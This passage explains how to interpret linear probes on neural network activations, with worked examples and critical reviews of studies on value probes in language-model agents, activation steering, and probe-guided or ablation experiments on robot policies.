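This makes patterns more stable than weights. Two units that are exact copies get the same pattern entry however the fit divides the weight between them. The conversion also shrinks the huge weights that OLS can put on directions in which the activations barely vary. For example, a weight of 10 on a principal direction with a standard deviation of 0.001 contributes 10 × 0.001² = 0.00001 to Cov(h)w. But the pattern doesn't depend on how the probe combines the units, so it can't show how the network combines them.

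### Why a pattern does not identify causes

Haufe and colleagues mention a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue. A researcher who wants to change a network's choice has a similar problem, and an activation pattern can point to the wrong unit.

Suppose the example has a third unit, h₃, which carries s without any flicker, and the native head computes the score as h₁ − 2h₂, giving h₃ zero weight. The three units are redundant, so OLS has many perfect solutions. The table gives the one with the smallest weights.

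| Unit | What it carries | OLS weight | Pattern | Change in the network's score when the unit rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | s + n | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | n/2 | −0.33 | 0 | −2 |
| h₃ | s | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |

The unit with the greatest effect on the score has a pattern of zero, and a unit with no effect has a pattern of 1. The OLS weights are no better, since the largest is on the unit that the head does not use. Without h₃, OLS would have recovered the head's weights of 1 and −2. Those weights correctly describe the effect of changing each unit, including the flicker unit, because this network uses h₂ to cancel the flicker in h₁.

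*Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* (Crosse, Zuk and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict brain recordings from a stimulus, from backward models, which reconstruct the stimulus from the recordings. A forward model's weights have a biological interpretation that a backward model's weights lack, partly because the stimulus causes the recorded activity. This gives brain researchers a reason to distrust a backward model's weights, but that reason doesn't fully apply to a probe fitted to action scores.

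A probe for the ball's column is a backward model because it predicts the ball's position from activations that the position affects. Its pattern estimates how the activations change with the position. A probe for the network's own scores runs in the same direction as the network, because the activations produce the scores. Its weights can correctly describe how the activations affect the scores if the head is linear and no unit is redundant. Its pattern shows only which activations tend to accompany a high score.

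### Three claims behind one name

Suppose a Catcher network scores left at 0.3 and right at 0.1 on a screen where only moving right will catch the ball. The scores alone establish that the network ranks left above right, though right is better under the rules of the game. Whether the network represents right as better is a separate question about its activations.

Suppose a network scores left higher when right is the better action. A probe fitted to the network's scores can't show whether the network represents right as better, because an accurate probe also scores left higher. A probe fitted to the true values might score right higher, which would show that the better action can be decoded. But that wouldn't show that the network represents right as better, because the probe might have computed the comparison instead. Even if the network did compute the comparison, it may not use the result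 to choose an action.

On screens where the network moves correctly, probes fitted to either target will usually rank the same action first, so a researcher has to look at the network's mistakes to tell which name fits.

The type of score also affects whether the probe's output can be called a value. Training pushes a Q-value towards the reward that will follow, so "the network's estimate of the value" is a fair name for it, even when the estimate is poor. That name isn't justified in the same way for a policy logit. A network trained to imitate a player may give "right" a high logit just because the player usually moved right on similar screens. A probe that reproduces this logit measures a preference. Calling it a value would imply that the logit estimates future reward, which the training never required.

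Sometimes a researcher can test a probe's label directly. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* trained probes to predict a measure of how close a robot was to succeeding at its task. If a probe reads success at the task in the instruction, its output should fall when the instruction names a different task, so the researchers swapped the instruction and kept the camera image fixed. For one probe on the robot policy Pi0.5, the original instruction got the higher score in 54% of 14,080 pairs. A probe on the same features with another random seed gave 45%, and a probe on a different layer gave 37%.

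The averages hide large differences between tasks. For the 54% probe, the original instruction scored higher in 91% of pairs for placing a bottle on a wine rack, but in only 9% for opening the top drawer. The output clearly depends on the instruction, but not in the way the name "success at this task" implies. The same kind of probe ranked frames from the same task and timestep correctly 92% of the time, so a probe can do well on a demanding prediction test and still have a misleading name.

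### Language models that choose the worse action

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, examined mistakes by three language models that act as agents: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. In their Grid task, the agent crosses a board of five by five cells and can see only the four cells next to it. The prompt lists the cells it has seen so far as free or blocked. The value of a move is

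V(s, a) = −(steps from the next cell to the goal),

counted along the shortest path on the known map, with unseen cells treated as free. At each layer, a linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the activations at the prompt's last token. The data came from 1,400 maps, of which Luo and colleagues used 1,200 for fitting and kept the rest for validation and testing.

The other task was WebShop, a simulated online shop. The value of clicking on a product was the average final reward over 40 continuations in which the model kept shopping on its own. The probe was a linear classifier that took the difference between the activations for two products and predicted which had the higher value. The targets in both tasks were therefore measures of how good the actions were, not the model's own scores.

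Luo and colleagues compared the probes with simple rules. In Grid, the rule was to minimise distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles. In WebShop, it was to pick the product whose description shared the most distinctive words with the shopping instruction. The Grid probe ranked moves correctly even where a known obstacle forced a detour and the distance rule gave the wrong order. In WebShop, the word-matching rule already performed well.

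The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the model's choice and the probe's were right.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
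| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation and conclude that the models represent the values of actions without reliably using them. In Grid, the contrast between the two middle columns is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it follows almost entirely from the probe's accuracy. A probe that is correct about 98% of the time can't be wrong in many of the states that the model gets right. A shortest-path program with no access to the activations would produce an even more lopsided table. The probe does show that a linear map can extract the better move from the model's activations when the model is about to make a worse one.

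Whether a move counts as wrong also depends on the definition of value. The prompt tells the model that an unknown cell is neither free nor blocked, while the target treats it as free. A cautious agent that kept to known cells would sometimes make "wrong" moves for a sensible reason. But caution can't explain most of the failures. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in only 13% of episodes and alternated between the same two actions at least once in 81% of episodes.

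### Whether the agent or the probe does the computing

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) write in *General agents contain world models* that supervised methods such as probing can leave it unclear whether a model of the world is in the agent, in the probe, or in the two together. This doubt applies to Luo and colleagues' Grid result, because the map is in the prompt and a separate set of linear probes recovered the status of all 25 cells at once in 72% to 80% of states. The value probe itself might therefore be working out the best move from the map.

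A linear probe can rank moves correctly on simple boards even when nothing in the activations compares one move with another. Suppose the activations contain the agent's column and row, the goal's column and row, and whether each neighbouring cell is blocked. The probe can score "right" as the goal's column minus the agent's column, "left" as the reverse, and "up" and "down" in the same way from the rows. It can then subtract a large number from the score of any blocked direction. These scores always rank a best move first on an open board, and they can also get the agent around a single adjacent obstacle.

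This simple sum fails when an obstacle is further away, because it then matters only if it lies between the agent and the goal. Success on such states is the best evidence for Luo and colleagues' interpretation. They also fitted probes that predicted the distance to the goal from every cell on the board, and these were much more accurate than the distance rule on cells where obstacles force a detour.

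A good fit isn't decisive, because a model's layers combine position, goal and obstacles in thousands of nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can fit many functions of such mixtures even when the network is untrained. The probes improve in the middle layers, which could mean either that the model works out distances there or that information about the map has reached the last token from earlier in the prompt. A probe at that token can't use the map until then.

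Two further controls would help settle the question: a linear probe fitted directly to the agent's position, the goal and the 25 cells, and the same value probe fitted to an untrained copy of the model. Luo and colleagues' baselines are fixed rules, not fitted to the data, so they can't show how much a fitted probe could compute from the map. The detour results make it plausible that the models do some of the computing, but how much is unknown.

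The chess network Leela, whose later layers sometimes overturn a winning move, is a clearer case because the earlier rankings come from the network's own output step rather than a fitted probe.

Richens and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using only the agent's choices. They consider an agent that accepts many different goals, and they offer it goals that it can satisfy in either of two ways. Its choice indicates which way is more likely to succeed, and a series of such choices reveals the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent can handle sequences of up to n subgoals and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the estimate is at most

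√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and a perfect agent, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability. The method needs no labelled examples, so there is no fitted probe to contribute knowledge of its own. However, the proof requires an agent that is reliably competent and can observe the whole environment, unlike the agents in Grid. The proof shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to predict the environment, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan.

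When we fit a probe to a network's own scores, the only uncertainty is how much of the later layers' computation the probe performs itself.

### Steering along the probe and against it

Luo and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations would change the models' choices. Their first method moved the activations along the probe's direction. In Grid, they calculated the smallest change that would shift the probe's four outputs by the desired amounts. This had little effect on the models' preferences at any layer. Larger changes moved preferences in the intended direction at some layers, but the results weren't consistent across tasks.

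The smallest change to the activations that alters a probe's output may have little effect on the rest of the network. OLS probes often have large weights on directions in which the activations barely vary, so a tiny movement along one of these directions is enough to change the probe's output.

Their alternative, Natural Value Transport, starts from pairs of cases with different values. In Grid, the two prompts in a pair are the same except that one cell is blocked in one and free in the other. Let Δvᵢ be the difference in the values that the probe reads from the two prompts, and Δhᵢ the difference in activations. The method finds the matrix B that minimises

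Σᵢ ωᵢ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²,

where ωᵢ is the weight given to a pair and λ is a ridge penalty. To change the values by δv, one adds Bδv to the activations. In WebShop, each pair consists of two products on the same page, with values estimated from the sampled continuations.

These changes shifted the models' preferences towards the better action more consistently, mainly in later layers. Random changes of the same size didn't consistently reproduce the effect, and neither did versions of the method with shuffled data or coordinates.

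Natural Value Transport predicts activations from values, which is the same direction as Haufe and colleagues' activation patterns and the opposite of a probe. When there is a single value, the solution is

B = Σᵢ ωᵢΔvᵢΔhᵢ / (Σᵢ ωᵢΔvᵢ² + λ).

The numerator measures how the activations vary with the value. B therefore points in essentially the same direction as the activation pattern of an OLS probe fitted to the same differences, and the penalty changes only B's length.

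The two flicker units show why this can work better. Suppose a probe reads the ball's position as h₁ − 2h₂, but the network's score depends only on h₁. The smallest change that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.2 to h₁ and subtracts 0.4 from h₂, so the score moves by only a fifth of what the probe's reading suggests. A change along the pattern adds 1 to h₁ and leaves h₂ alone, so the score moves by the full amount. This change imitates what happens when the ball moves, so later layers are likely to respond, however they read the ball's position.

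For the same reason, successful steering doesn't confirm that the models use values. Blocking a cell in Grid changes both the distances to the goal and the model's record of which cells are blocked, and B can pick up both. A model that avoided blocked cells could respond to the steering without computing distances. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the altered prompt may change more than value information. Shuffling the pairs doesn't rule out this explanation, because it breaks the link with both blocked cells and distances. In WebShop, B can also pick up anything that tends to distinguish better products from worse ones, such as words that match the instruction.

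Luo and colleagues then used the probe to pick the better action and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it. On 100 Grid maps, success rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. In WebShop, the average reward rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Grid, the controller also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the probe's best valid move, which may account for some of the improvement.

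These gains show that the combination is useful. If a shortest-path program had replaced the probe in Grid, it could have picked the moves at least as well, but the better results would not have been evidence that the model represented the values.

### Choosing a robot's actions with a probe

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* describes another outside controller, for Pi0.5 in a simulator. Each time the robot had to plan, the policy proposed 16 sequences of actions. The controller tried the first five actions of each sequence in the simulator and scored the resulting scene with the probe. It then rewound the simulator and carried out only the five actions it chose. If any of the trial runs completed the task, the controller chose among those by the probe's score. Otherwise it chose by the sum of the probe's score and the simulator's reward, after putting both on the same scale.

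The table gives the success rates. Each method had 300 attempts at the plate and wine-rack tasks and 150 at the drawer task.

| Task | Policy's usual action | Random choice among 16 | Probe and simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Put a bottle on a wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

On the plate task, the method gained 17.6 percentage points over the usual action, but choosing randomly among the 16 proposals also gained 7. The other 10.6 points came from the probe and the simulator together. The researchers didn't test a controller that used only the simulator's success signal and reward, so the probe's own contribution is unknown. The method took about 480 seconds per attempt on this task, compared with 22 for the policy alone.

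A smaller experiment trained a scorer that needs less compute to imitate the controller's preferences. Choosing with this scorer succeeded 43 times out of 50 on the top drawer, compared with 35 for random choice, but only 23 times out of 50 on the middle drawer, compared with 25 for random choice.

The paper suggests that Pi0.5's representation contains information about success that the policy doesn't fully use. The probe may well read such information, but in this experiment it read it from scenes that the simulator produced after trying each action. Pi0.5 wouldn't normally have those scenes when choosing an action, so the gains don't show that the policy already had the information it needed to pick the better one.

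### Removing the directions that predict a robot's actions

Removing a probe's direction is a more direct test of whether the network needs it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) fitted ridge probes to predict each component of a robot's action, such as movement along one axis or the position of the gripper. Motor commands are not scores for competing options, but they are closer to a network's own output than a map or a distance is. The probes reached an R² of 97% to 98%.

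Grant, Zhao and Wang then removed the probes' directions from the activations and found that the robots failed at their tasks. They conclude that the network relies on the information in these directions. That is plausible, but they report no success rate for this test and don't compare it with removing random directions, so the failures could also be due to general damage to the activations.

Another experiment in the paper shows that general damage is a real possibility. When the researchers replaced part of Pi0.5's activations at two layers with random vectors of the same length, success fell from 95% to 30% on one set of tasks and from 92% to 0% on another. A robot's failure after an intervention is therefore weak evidence about what the altered activations contained.

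A specific change in behaviour is more informative. When the researchers copied in activations from a different task, Pi0.5 followed that task's movements in 99.6% of cases. With the random vectors, its movements were closer to the other task's about as often as expected by chance. This is good evidence that the copied activations guide movement, although the copying replaced far more than the probes' directions.

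Some evidence also suggests that directions related to actions matter more than others. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split Pi0.5's activations into features. Removing features selected with linear probes for motor commands lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points on one set of tasks, while removing features associated with concepts left it at 93%.

The same paper reports a case in which a probe detects information that a policy often doesn't need. In every policy that takes instructions, a linear probe on the late layers classified the kind of instruction the robot had received with more than 99% accuracy. Yet on tasks where the scene made the goal clear, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the OpenVLA robot policy, succeeded 96% of the time with an empty instruction and 100% with the correct one. On tasks where the same scene allowed several goals, removing the instruction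 cut success from 98% to 12%. How much a policy depends on information a probe can detect may therefore vary from one set of states to another.
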